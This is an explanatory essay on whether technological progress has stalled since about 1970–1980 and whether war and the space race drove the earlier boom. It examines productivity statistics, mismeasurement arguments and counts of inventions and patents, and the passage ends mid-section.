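# Has technological progress stalled since about 1980, and did war and the space race drive what came before?

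## The claim, its premises and the measures it relies on

The stagnation thesis is the view that technological progress has been markedly slower since some date between 1970 and 1980 than in the decades before. Economists, investors and science writers have argued for versions of it since about 2010, mostly with American evidence. Some also argue that the Second World War, the Cold War and the race to the Moon drove technology forward in the mid-twentieth century, and that nothing since has driven it as strongly.

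The science writer Michael Hanlon argued in *The golden quarter*, a 2014 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that most of what makes the modern world modern dates from about 1945 to 1971, or at least began to develop then. He lists the contraceptive pill, electronics, computers and the beginnings of the internet, nuclear power, television, antibiotics, spaceflight, the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, mass air travel and the campaign against smallpox. He also includes civil rights, feminism and decolonisation. The list is hard to test as a whole because no single measure covers both a vaccine and a protest movement.

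In Hanlon's account, progress since 1971 has mostly been refinement. A scheduled flight from London to New York took eight hours in both 1971 and 2014, and Concorde, which took three, no longer flew. Cars had become safer and more fuel-efficient but were still the same kind of machine. On the official figures he cites, American death rates from cancer fell by only 5 per cent between 1950 and 2005, despite more than $100 billion of federal spending since 1970. Gene therapy was not yet in routine use, there had been no second Green Revolution, and nobody had been to the Moon for 42 years. He makes exceptions for the internet and the decoding of the human genome, though he was still waiting for the genome's medical benefits. Hanlon chose these examples to illustrate his conclusion, and a writer who disagreed could fill a page with advances made since 1971, so a list like this can't establish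 the rate of progress.

Hanlon considers war and public money as causes and finds neither sufficient. He accepts that war sped up some technologies, and he thinks the Moon landing would never have happened without the Cold War. But penicillin, the jet engine and the atomic bomb were all in preparation before the fighting started, and in his view they would have come anyway. He finds public money a more promising explanation at first, because tax-funded universities produced so many of the period's technical advances. Yet he says government research spending has kept rising since in most industrial countries, in real and relative terms. The United States doesn't fit this pattern well, since its federal research spending has fallen as a share of GDP since the 1960s. Hanlon instead blames aversion to risk. Approval of a new drug in the United States took less than eight years in the 1960s and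 nearly 13 by the 1990s. Boeing took the 747 from drawing board to first flight in under five years, while Airbus needed 15 for the A380.

An invention that would have come anyway might still have come later without war. If war brought the jet airliner forward by ten years, it still explains part of why so many new things appeared after 1945. It may also explain part of why fewer appeared later, because an invention that arrives early is missing from the decade in which it would otherwise have appeared.

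Hanlon was drawing on an existing argument. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, named it in his short book *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He dates the start of the slowdown to 1973 and, on a podcast for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, put its end at 2016 or 2017. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, said in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026) that progress began to slow in the late 1960s and that the effects showed sharply in the oil shocks of the 1970s. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, used productivity statistics and found two slowdowns, one after 1970 and another after 2006. Hanlon and these three all date the start of the slowdown to before 1980.

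### The argument in numbered premises

The popular version of the argument runs as follows, though none of these four writers accepts all of it.

1. Technological progress slowed sharply at some point between 1970 and 1980.
2. The decades before that were exceptional.
3. War, the Cold War and the space race caused the exceptional pace.
4. Those causes are gone.
5. Therefore the coming decades will bring little of comparable weight.

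Cowen comes closest to stating the middle part of the claim. In a newspaper piece that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?* (2014), he named nuclear power, the computer and the modern aircraft as innovations that the American government pushed to defeat the Axis or win the Cold War. He suggested that a more peaceful world may make fast growth less urgent and therefore less likely. He credits the possibility of war, rather than the fighting itself, with focusing governments on basic decisions such as paying for science, and he adds that too high a chance of war would hurt growth. The British innovation foundation Nesta reports that two commentators agree that the Cold War, with its large military build-ups and relatively few wars, was unusually fruitful. So premise 3 could be true of the Cold War without being true of war in general.

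Progress could have slowed sharply even if war had little to do with its earlier pace. Hanlon holds roughly that combination of views, and Gordon's dates lend it some support. His half-century of fast progress starts in 1920, about two decades before the United States entered the Second World War, so the war cannot easily explain those early years. It is also possible that war drove mid-century technology and that commercial research then took over without any slowdown.

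Premise 2 affects how to interpret the slowdown. If the decades before 1970 were extraordinary, the slowdown is a return to normal and needs no special explanation. But if they were ordinary, progress has since fallen below its normal rate and something has gone wrong. Thiel leans toward the second reading, and blames a culture that became averse to risk.

He also complicates the premises about war. He says the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos worked because money could scale up an existing free market of scientists, but the bureaucracy that came with the money did damage over the following decades. If he is right, the war helped cause both the boom and, later, part of the slump, so a new Cold War would not be an obvious remedy.

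The old causes may not all be gone. The Soviet Union and the Moon race of the 1960s are gone, but large research budgets remain, and Cowen's description of a peaceful world predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Even if the first four premises are granted, the conclusion needs a fifth, that nothing else will drive progress as war did. Cowen accepts that there was a long slowdown but rejects the forecast. He thinks mRNA vaccines and AI have probably ended the stagnation, and when a friend asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered, "Not much." Gordon reaches a gloomy forecast without any premise about war. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he argued that American growth was heading for half or less of its 1.9 per cent annual rate of 1860 to 2007, even if innovation kept up the pace of the two decades before 2007. His reasons include demography,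 education, inequality and debt. His forecast is about incomes, so a reader could accept it and still expect plenty of invention. In the same paper, Gordon raises the possibility that the 250 years of rapid progress since 1750 will prove to be a unique episode, which would make the mid-century boom a peak within a much longer exceptional period.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Much of the disagreement over premise 2 comes from people dating different events. Invention is the first working version of a technology, innovation is its first practical or commercial use, and diffusion is its spread through the economy.

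The jet engine went through invention, innovation and diffusion in a few decades. The invention dates from 1937, when Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, ran a jet engine on a test bench in England. Innovation followed in 1944, when Britain and Germany put jet fighters into service, and in 1952, when the Comet airliner began carrying passengers. Diffusion came mainly after 1958, when Boeing introduced the 707, which Thiel, in First Things' *Back to the Future* (2020), associates with routine transcontinental flight. Counting inventions therefore dates the jet to the 1930s, before the war, while counting first uses dates it to the war and counting passengers dates it to the middle of Hanlon's Golden Quarter.

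Hanlon's list mixes these dates. He counts antibiotics among the products of the years after 1945, when they reached ordinary patients, whereas Thiel dates penicillin to the 1920s, when Alexander Fleming discovered it.

The mid-twentieth century looks much less inventive when technologies are sorted by date of invention. Tanner Greer, on his blog The Scholar's Stage (2022), summarises the work of Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy and technology. Smil traces electric motors, transformers, internal combustion engines, aluminium smelting, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia to the years 1867 to 1914. He counts only nuclear fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics as twentieth-century advances of equal importance. Greer concludes that the 1950s were more a time when ordinary Americans gained access to existing technologies than a time of new invention. This seriously challenges premise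 2, at least if the premise is about invention. It weakens premise 3 less, since fission and rocketry were both developed in weapons programmes. Greer also judges progress by energy and materials, a measure that almost guarantees computing a low score.

People complained of stagnation before it supposedly began. In 1967, well inside the Golden Quarter, the management writer Peter Drucker judged that economic development had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913. He thought that, apart from plastics, the main industries driving growth were already mature or fast maturing by 1913. Isegoria's blog post *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* reproduces the passage. A keen observer could evidently live through the spread of earlier inventions and see no real progress, which is a reason to be careful in judging the past twenty years.

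### Stall or slowdown

A stall means progress is near zero, while a slowdown means it continues at a lower rate. The claim tends to be worded as a stall. Hanlon writes of a halt, and Penguin Random House, Cowen's publisher, advertises his book with the phrase "technological plateau". The evidence usually shows a slowdown. A Cato Institute review of the book points out that median family income, one of Cowen's main pieces of evidence, grew after 1973, but more slowly than between 1945 and 1973.

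Something that improves by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. If the rate falls to 1 per cent, doubling takes about 70. People living through that slowdown would still see a great deal of improvement, so better phones rule out a stall but not a slowdown. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, defines the hypothesis, in a passage quoted on LessWrong, as a significant slowdown in scientific, technological and economic progress since about 1970. Any of the three can slow without the others, so it matters which is supposed to have slowed.

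### Measuring technology by subtraction

Technological progress has no natural unit, so the argument relies heavily on economic statistics. In a 2011 essay quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, Thiel explicitly reasoned that if economic gains have been limited, then perhaps scientific and technological progress has been too. How far that inference holds depends on what the statistics include.

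The simplest one is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers merely have more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined, and the Chicago economist Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), describes it as the more direct measure of what an economy is able to produce. Nobody observes it. Economists calculate it by subtraction, a method they call growth accounting:

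TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

The weights approximate the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Using them assumes that each input earns roughly what it adds to output, so 1 per cent more capital should yield about 0.3 per cent more output.

In an invented country that only bakes bread, output grows by 3 per cent in one year, the stock of ovens by 4 per cent and bakers' hours by 1 per cent. The ovens account for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and the hours for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 for TFP. Output per hour rises by 2 per cent, 0.9 points more than TFP, because there are more ovens per baker.

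In real data, estimates of TFP growth are sensitive to the weights on capital and labour. For American private business outside farming in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives output growth of 2.6 per cent, capital growth of 2.7 per cent and labour growth of 1.1 per cent. With the textbook weights, those figures give TFP growth of 1.0 per cent. The bureau's own estimate is 0.8 per cent, about a fifth lower, because its figures imply a weight on capital nearer 0.4.

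The remainder after the subtraction includes everything the inputs don't explain, and technology is only part of it. The economics newsletter The Overshoot lists experience, education, cheaper inputs and harder work among the things that can raise output per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics removes some of this from TFP by weighting hours according to workers' age, education and sex, but effort and idle capacity are harder to remove. Syverson thinks the jump and fall in American productivity during the pandemic mostly reflected changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that firms may also shed surplus hours after a downturn, which raises output per hour without new technology. In the first quarter of 2025 American TFP fell at an annual rate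 of 3.88 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *You Can See the End of the Great Stagnation* (2025), which is too fast to be explained by lost know-how. Long averages are safer, and Gordon takes his between years with similar unemployment.

Even when averaged over long periods, productivity growth can fall because the mix of industries changes, not because technology slows. Suppose productivity grows by 4 per cent a year in factories and not at all in services. If factories shrink from half of the economy to a quarter, overall growth drops from 2 per cent to 1, though technology in each sector advances as fast as before. Brink Lindsey raised this objection when he interviewed Cowen for the Niskanen Center. Cowen accepted the logic but doubted that it was the main explanation.

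New technologies can also distort the timing of measured productivity growth. Firms that adopt one have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Standard accounts record the cost of this effort but do not count the valuable organisation it builds as output, so they understate productivity at first. Later the reorganised firm produces more, but the accounts still omit the organisation from its inputs, so they overstate productivity. Syverson and his co-authors found that the understatement can last well over a decade and add up to a double-digit percentage. Computers spread through American business during the disputed decades, so some of the slow growth on record may be an error of this kind.

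Other gains hardly enter TFP at all. Cowen gives the example of a medical advance that adds six years to everyone's life, which could even lower measured productivity though people would clearly be better off. The American series above covers only private business. A series like that captures the end of smallpox and the Moon landing, both on Hanlon's list, only through what contractors sold to the government and what firms later did with the results.

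## Whether productivity growth slowed, and when

American productivity growth did slow, but not steadily or permanently. The table shows its average rate in private business outside farming, split at the years when the pace changed most.

| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | about 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1973–95 | about 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2004–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
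| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The TFP column uses the official annual index from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. The labour productivity figures from 1995 on combine the matching FRED index with period averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The first two labour productivity figures are approximate and come from the bureau's longer series, which covers a slightly wider sector.

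After 1973, TFP growth fell by more than four-fifths. Growth in output per hour only about halved, because workers kept getting more equipment and schooling. If TFP had kept growing at its 1948–73 pace, it would have reached its 2025 level by 1992.

### The break came before 1980

Productivity growth slowed several years before 1980. The TFP index was 76.3 in 1973 and 76.5 in 1980. Comparing those years slightly exaggerates the slowdown, because 1973 was a boom year and 1980 a recession year, but growth was also slow between the boom years 1973 and 1979, at 0.4 per cent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009) likewise dates the slowdown from the early 1970s, and puts its end in 1995.

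Moving the break to 1980 also makes the slowdown look smaller, because it adds seven years of almost no TFP growth to the earlier period. TFP grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 1980 and by 0.8 per cent from 1980 to 2025. With the break at 1973, the rates are 1.9 and 0.7 per cent.

The slowdown may have begun earlier, in the late 1960s. TFP rose by 2.1 per cent a year from 1948 to 1966, but by less than 1 per cent in total over the next four years, which fits Thiel's view that progress began to slow then. It then jumped by 9 per cent between 1970 and 1973. Annual figures vary too much to show whether the trend broke in 1966 and was briefly hidden by a boom, or broke in 1973. In either case, the slowdown was under way by the mid-1970s, more than fifteen years before the Cold War ended, so the end of the Cold War can't have started it.

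"Stalled" is a fair word for TFP in part of this period. The index rose by less than 0.5 per cent in total between 1978 and 1990. Output per hour in American business kept growing, but nearly all the gain came from more capital and better-educated workers.

The revival that began in 1995 rules out an unbroken stall since 1980. For nine years output per hour grew faster than it had in the postwar boom, and TFP grew at about four-fifths of its postwar rate. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026), which covers all business including farms, also shows this faster growth, with output per hour rising 3.3 per cent a year in 1996–2004, compared with 1.5 per cent in 2005–22.

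Average growth over the half century was slow despite nine good years, so supporters of the stagnation thesis can call those years an interruption. But they then have to account for two slowdowns with a boom between them, as Gordon describes, and an explanation that fits only the 1970s won't cover the second. The boom also shows that slow growth can end after two decades with little warning.

### Western Europe and Japan

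Productivity growth also fell in other rich countries after 1973, and by more than in the United States, which makes a purely American cause less likely. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer put growth in output per hour in the 15 older members of the European Union at 2.4 per cent a year in 1973–95, down from roughly 5 per cent in the two decades before.

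Much of that fall would have happened even if world technology had kept advancing at the same pace. In 1950 Western Europe was far behind the United States, and its firms could grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that American firms already used. If the leading country grows by 2 per cent a year, a follower that starts at half its level has to grow by about 4.8 per cent a year to catch up in 25 years. Once it has caught up, its growth drops to 2 per cent, even though invention has not slowed anywhere. Japan's growth had further to fall because it started further behind, at roughly a fifth of American output per hour in 1950.

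The period after 1995 is more informative, because Western Europe had nearly closed the gap by then. Van Ark and colleagues found that American productivity growth rose to 2.3 per cent a year in 1995–2006, while Europe's fell to 1.5 per cent. European firms could buy the same computers, so the difference points more to how businesses used technology, or to which industries each economy had, than to the supply of inventions. The comparison is less certain than it looks, because successive releases of the main European industry database give different answers for 1995–2007.

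Productivity growth was slow nearly everywhere after about 2004. In *Productivity in the world economy during and after the pandemic*, Fernald and Li (2023) found large swings in many countries after 2020, mostly typical of recessions and recoveries, and no clear departure from the earlier slow trend.

### Could the slowdown be an error of measurement?

Some economists and technologists reply that progress continued but statisticians failed to measure it. A search engine is free to use, so its value to users isn't counted in GDP. A new phone may cost the same as the old one and do far more. If statisticians don't treat the improvement as a fall in price, they underestimate growth in output.

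Both complaints are correct, but neither is enough to explain the slowdown, because statisticians also missed a great deal before 1973, including much of the benefit of antibiotics and television. If the statistics always understate growth by 1 point a year, then recorded growth of 2.8 and 1.5 per cent means true growth of 3.8 and 2.5 per cent, and the drop is still 1.3 points. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the error increased when recorded growth slowed, and by enough to account for the drop.

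Unmeasured free digital goods cannot explain the first slowdown, because there were none in 1973. If that slowdown was a measurement error, the statistics must have missed a very large amount of output for some other reason. Had TFP kept its earlier pace, it would have been about 41 per cent higher in 1995 than recorded. The shift of work into health care, finance and other services, whose output is hard to count, could account for some of that gap, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

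The objection fits the second slowdown, after 2004, better because that slowdown coincides with smartphones and social media. Syverson tested the objection in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He first calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, the American economy would have produced at least $3 trillion more in 2015, about a sixth of its GDP, or some $9,300 per person.

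He then checked for this hidden growth in four ways. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much they relied on digital technology. If digital goods had concealed the growth, the slowdown should have been bigger in countries that make or use more of them. Published estimates of what consumers gain from the internet fell far short of the missing $3 trillion. The industries that make digital products were also too small to account for the missing output unless they had grown at several times their recorded rate. For example, an industry that makes up 8 per cent of the economy would have to be producing three times its recorded output to account for a shortfall of 16 per cent of the economy.

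Syverson's last test compared two ways of measuring GDP, adding up spending and adding up incomes. If companies pay staff to make products that they give away, the wages should appear in the income total but no sales should appear in the spending total. Recorded income did exceed recorded spending after 2004. But the gap had opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits rather than the high pay expected if companies were giving products away.

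David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), tried correcting the figures directly. They agreed that official prices understated the improvement in computers and communications equipment. But that error was already large in 1995–2004, when American factories made more of the equipment. As production moved abroad, more of the understated improvement was in other countries' output. Correcting for it therefore adds more to American growth before 2004 than after, which makes the measured slowdown in labour productivity larger.

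Their answer on free services is partly about what TFP is meant to measure, which is how well businesses turn labour and capital into goods for sale. Finding a route in seconds on a phone is a real gain in how someone uses leisure time, but it does not mean that businesses have become more productive in this sense. They also judged the gains from free services too small to make up for the slower growth of market output.

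That last judgement is open to challenge. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer for search engines alone was about $17,500, which is more than Syverson's figure for missing output per person. People would presumably have named large sums for running water or the telephone too, and GDP never included those sums either. The result is good evidence that output is a poor measure of welfare, but it can't show that growth has not slowed without a matching survey from 1965, which doesn't exist.

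### Constant steps or constant percentages

Measuring progress by growth rates means assuming that it compounds. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, questioned this assumption in *Additive Growth* (2022). He found that total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States and other countries tends to rise by a roughly constant amount each year, and that a straight line fits the record better than steady percentage growth.

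If an economy's productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, it grows by 2 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent a year once it reaches 200, 50 years later. The growth rate halves even though the yearly gain stays the same. Productivity takes 50 years to double the first time and 100 years the second, whereas at a constant growth rate of 2 per cent it would double about every 35 years.

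If Philippon is right, we should expect some of the fall in the growth rate shown in the table. The official index provides a rough check. It equals 100 in 2017, so one point is 1 per cent of that year's productivity. The index rose by an average of 1.14 points a year in 1948–73, 0.24 in 1973–95, 1.31 in 1995–2004 and 0.57 in 2004–19. It has risen by an average of 1.08 points a year since 2019.

On this measure, the gains since 2019 are almost as large as those of the postwar boom, and the gains of 1995–2004 were larger. A TFP growth rate of 1.0 per cent is so much lower than 1.9 per cent mainly because the level of TFP is now much higher. This is a strong argument against treating the recent percentages as proof that invention has weakened.

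The idea that productivity rises by a constant amount each year does not fit the two decades after 1973, when the yearly gain shrank to about a fifth of its earlier postwar size, or the years from 2004 to 2019, when it was half its earlier postwar size. If the earlier gains had continued, the index would have stood at about 135 in 2025, and the growth rate would have fallen gradually to about 0.8 per cent. The recorded growth rate for 2025 is 0.8 per cent, but the index stands at 108, a fifth below the level that constant gains would have produced.

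A straight line from 1948 to 2025 passes about 9 points below the actual figure for 1973, and a curve of constant percentage growth passes about 14 points below it. The straight line comes closer but still doesn't capture the slowdown after 1973.

Philippon allows for occasional breaks, when the size of the yearly gain changes, and places one for the United States around 1930. If that date is right, the larger gains began before the Second World War. His finding also matters for forecasts. Projecting constant growth of 2 per cent a year means assuming that the yearly gains will keep getting larger, and the American record since 1948 gives little support for that.

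### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Productivity has grown faster recently than in the 2010s, and economists disagree about why. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent over the previous business cycle. The recent rate matches the average since 1947 but is well below that of the late 1990s.

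Estimates of recent productivity growth depend heavily on the starting year. TFP grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025 but by only 0.7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025. The second figure is lower because it includes the fall in productivity in 2022, when the pandemic surge unwound. Fernald and colleagues concluded in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (2024) that the boom and bust after 2020 had been cyclical, and that the slow growth trend dating from 2004 had broadly continued.

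Revisions have since moved the figures in both directions. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. This raised its estimate of productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8 to 3.0 per cent, and helped lift the average since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Less than three weeks later the Bureau cut its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of 2.8 per cent to 1.8, as the trade site FloorDaily reported in *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). It also cut its estimate for the whole of 2025 from 2.2 to 2.1 per cent. By May the figure for the last quarter was 1.6 per cent.

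Growth then dropped to 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 before recovering. The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose by a more ordinary 2.1 per cent, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

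TFP growth is weaker, and weaker still after the San Francisco Fed adjusts it for utilisation. The adjustment, which Fernald developed, subtracts an estimate of the change in how hard firms are working their existing workers and machines. For the second quarter of 2026, the Fed estimates that TFP fell at an annual rate of 0.34 per cent while utilisation rose at 1.85 per cent, which leaves a 2.19 per cent rate of decline for technology and efficiency.

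CSIS reports that this adjusted measure grew by 0.07 per cent over the year to the first quarter and fell by 0.42 per cent over the year to the second. Economists cannot observe utilisation directly, so they infer it from signs such as changes in hours per worker. The estimated rise in utilisation over the year to the second quarter, about 1.5 per cent, was larger than the growth in unadjusted TFP, so a modest error in the estimate could turn a small gain into a small loss. The series is good evidence that there has been no large technological surge in the data so far, but it is too sensitive to such errors to be good evidence of a decline.

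One reading is that AI has begun to raise productivity and that TFP will follow. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model in which the economy switches between long spells of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57 per cent chance that the economy was in a fast spell using labour productivity, and 21 per cent using adjusted TFP. They attribute the gap to firms buying AI equipment and software, which gives each worker more capital, while wider gains in efficiency have yet to appear.

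They found a similar split in the 1990s, when labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996. They then ran the model on data ending in 1997 to see what an economist could have known at the time. The estimated probability of a boom was rising but far from certain, though a boom was in fact under way. Weak TFP figures today are therefore equally compatible with a boom that has already started and with no boom. The 1990s are also only one precedent, which the researchers chose because it ended well.

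Musalem (2026), president of the St. Louis Fed, is more doubtful in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. He calls AI a plausible contributor but probably not the only one, since firms facing higher costs have invested in many kinds of automation. In early 2026, his staff estimated a 25 per cent chance that the economy had entered a spell of fast productivity growth.

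The argument that the recent pickup in productivity growth is cyclical is based on hours worked. In the CSIS analysis, the economist Philip Luck finds that output has grown about as fast as in 2013–19, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 to 5 per cent a year. Luck attributes the recent slowdown in labour input to firms keeping more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and later letting the surplus run down, which temporarily raises output per hour.

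Luck tested this across industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus labour cut back most after 2022. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted where hours fell or where productivity accelerated. This is the best evidence on either side, because it compares industries that should differ if AI were responsible. But the industry productivity figures end in 2024, so they cannot rule out an effect from the AI that firms have adopted since.

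The cyclical account also becomes less convincing the longer strong growth lasts, because firms can shed surplus staff only once. Output per hour was still rising by about 2 per cent a year in late 2026, some five years after the supposed hoarding. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists linked the strong figures to solid output and weak growth in hours. Slow hiring alone does not settle the question, since it could reflect a labour force that is hardly growing, cautious employers or software doing the work.

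*AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) puts productivity growth at about 2 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and calls this only slightly above the 2004–19 trend. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included an allowance for AI in its productivity forecast for the first time. Luck estimates that treating the recent pick-up as lasting could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years if it proves temporary.

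## What counts of inventions, patents and papers show

Productivity statistics measure technology only through its effect on output, so several researchers have counted inventions, patents and scientific papers instead. Their counts give different dates for the peak of progress, but none of the best-known counts puts it between 1945 and 1973. This makes premise 2, that the decades before the slowdown were exceptional, harder to defend as a claim about invention.

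### Lists of major inventions

In a much-discussed paper, *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, estimated that innovation per person peaked in 1873. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology, divided the number in each year by the world's population, and fitted a curve to the results. Before the curve was fitted, the rate was highest in the decade around 1845.

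The number of innovations did not fall after 1873. Huebner's list has more from the twentieth century than from the nineteenth, but world population grew faster than the number of innovations. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that Huebner put the 2005 rate at seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. The world had about 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so that rate means roughly four developments a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005.

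Dividing the number of inventions by population gives a rough idea of how hard it is for an average person to invent something new, though dividing by research effort would give a better one. Inventions per person don't measure how much new technology people get, because any number of people can use the same invention, such as the design of a vaccine.

Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, found a similar split across measures of progress. Many per-head figures were slowing, while totals were usually doing well. World output, for instance, had recently grown by 3 to 4 per cent a year, much faster than they think plausible for earlier centuries, even as growth per head slowed in rich countries. They think the answer depends on how much weight each kind of figure gets. Totals are more relevant to the stagnation thesis, which is about how fast technology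 changes, while per-head figures are more useful for explaining why that change might slow.

Huebner also used his curve to forecast the end of innovation. He estimated that humanity had reached 85 per cent of the technology that will ever be economically feasible, and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. These percentages depend on his choice of a bell curve, which falls towards zero and covers a finite total, so fitting one to data with a peak will produce a limit. The only alternative he tested was endless exponential growth. His comparison can't rule out that innovation will level off or come in waves.

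He supported the list with American patents per head, which peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* reports that this figure had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. John Smart, president of a think tank that studies accelerating change, used newer data and put it at 95 per cent of the peak. The decline nearly reversed in twenty years, so it is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The recovery is also not strong evidence of more invention, since firms may have started to patent more of what they do.

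Huebner also found lower rates of innovation during both world wars, and he points out that the decade with the highest rate had no major war. This is only slight evidence against premise 3, because wartime research may produce results years later.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary. Two newer lists suggest that the choice matters a great deal. *Three centuries of technological innovation* (Okie, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 400 major inventions from 1690 to 1990. In most categories, the number of inventions per period peaked in the 1800s, even without dividing by population, which supports Huebner's early peak. Medical and communication technologies, however, kept rising.

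Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, reached a different result with a much longer list of 54,079 innovations, which they extracted from Wikipedia using language models. By their count, American innovations per head have risen steadily for two centuries. Britain's have stagnated since its early industrial lead, and those of Germany and France fell after the Second World War. The list may favour recent technology, since Wikipedia's volunteer editors choose what to write about. Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patent applications across countries for 1970 to 1999, which is a good test of whether the list favours English-speaking countries but not of whether it favours recent decades.

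All these lists also give every entry the same weight. Huebner's source has 37 entries for space shuttle missions. Cowen and Southwood contrast Leonardo da Vinci's 1485 drawing of a flying machine, which had essentially no effect on society, with the heavy plough, which raised harvests across northern Europe. A simple count could treat the two as equals. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, therefore preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing. He noted that some had grown exponentially and others had not.

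### The late recognition of recent inventions

Any historical list of inventions is least reliable for the most recent decades, because an invention's importance becomes clear only after people have used it for a while and built on it. In 1935, a historian listing the major inventions of the previous ten years would probably have left out penicillin. Fleming had discovered it in 1928, but nobody could yet make it in useful amounts.

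This delay can make invention seem to decline when it hasn't. Suppose that every decade produces 100 major inventions, and that historians recognise 40 of them within ten years, 70 within thirty and all 100 within seventy. A book published in 2000 would then list 100 inventions from the 1930s, 70 from the 1970s and 40 from the 1990s. Invention would appear to have fallen by 60 per cent, although the rate had not changed. An edition published in 2070 would list all 100 for the 1990s, and the apparent decline would have moved to the middle of the twenty-first century.

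The usual remedy is to leave out recent years. Buera and colleagues stop at 1999 to give Wikipedia's editors time to record earlier inventions. This works only if historians recognise inventions within that time, and nobody can be sure how long it will take them to recognise the ones they have missed so far.

Late recognition could explain much of the low rate of invention Huebner found for the 1980s and 1990s, and so some of the steep fall in his forecast. It does not explain the early peak he found, because the rate was already falling between 1900 and 1950, and by 2004 historians had had at least half a century to judge the inventions of those years.

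Historians can also make the opposite mistake and include recent events that later turn out to be minor. The shuttle missions may be an example. So the recent end of a list could be too short or too long, and the error will affect any forecast of future inventions based on that list.

Smart argued that recent progress might also be missing because much of it now happens "under the hood", in software and automated design, where few people notice it. A Toyota Prius and a Model T are both cars, but the technology inside them is very different. Huebner answered that a change too small for historians to notice is probably minor. This is fair for any single improvement, but thousands of small ones can add up to a large improvement that a list of events would still miss.

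### Breakthrough patents

Patents avoid part of the hindsight problem because the patent office records each one when it grants it. Most patents are of little importance, so many researchers identify the important ones by counting how often later patents cite them. This works badly for older inventions, because the American patent office did not record citations consistently until 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, for example, has no recorded citation before 1956.

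In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2020), Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues instead compared the wording of patents. They looked for patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones, reasoning that such a patent introduced something new that others took up.

Their data cover more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They gave each pair of patents a similarity score between 0, for no words in common, and 1, for the same words in the same proportions. They gave rare words more weight than common ones, judging rarity at the date of the earlier patent. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Thousands of later patents use it too, so a method based on its overall frequency would give it almost no weight, even though it was new when Tesla's patent appeared.

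They then calculated each patent's importance as a ratio:

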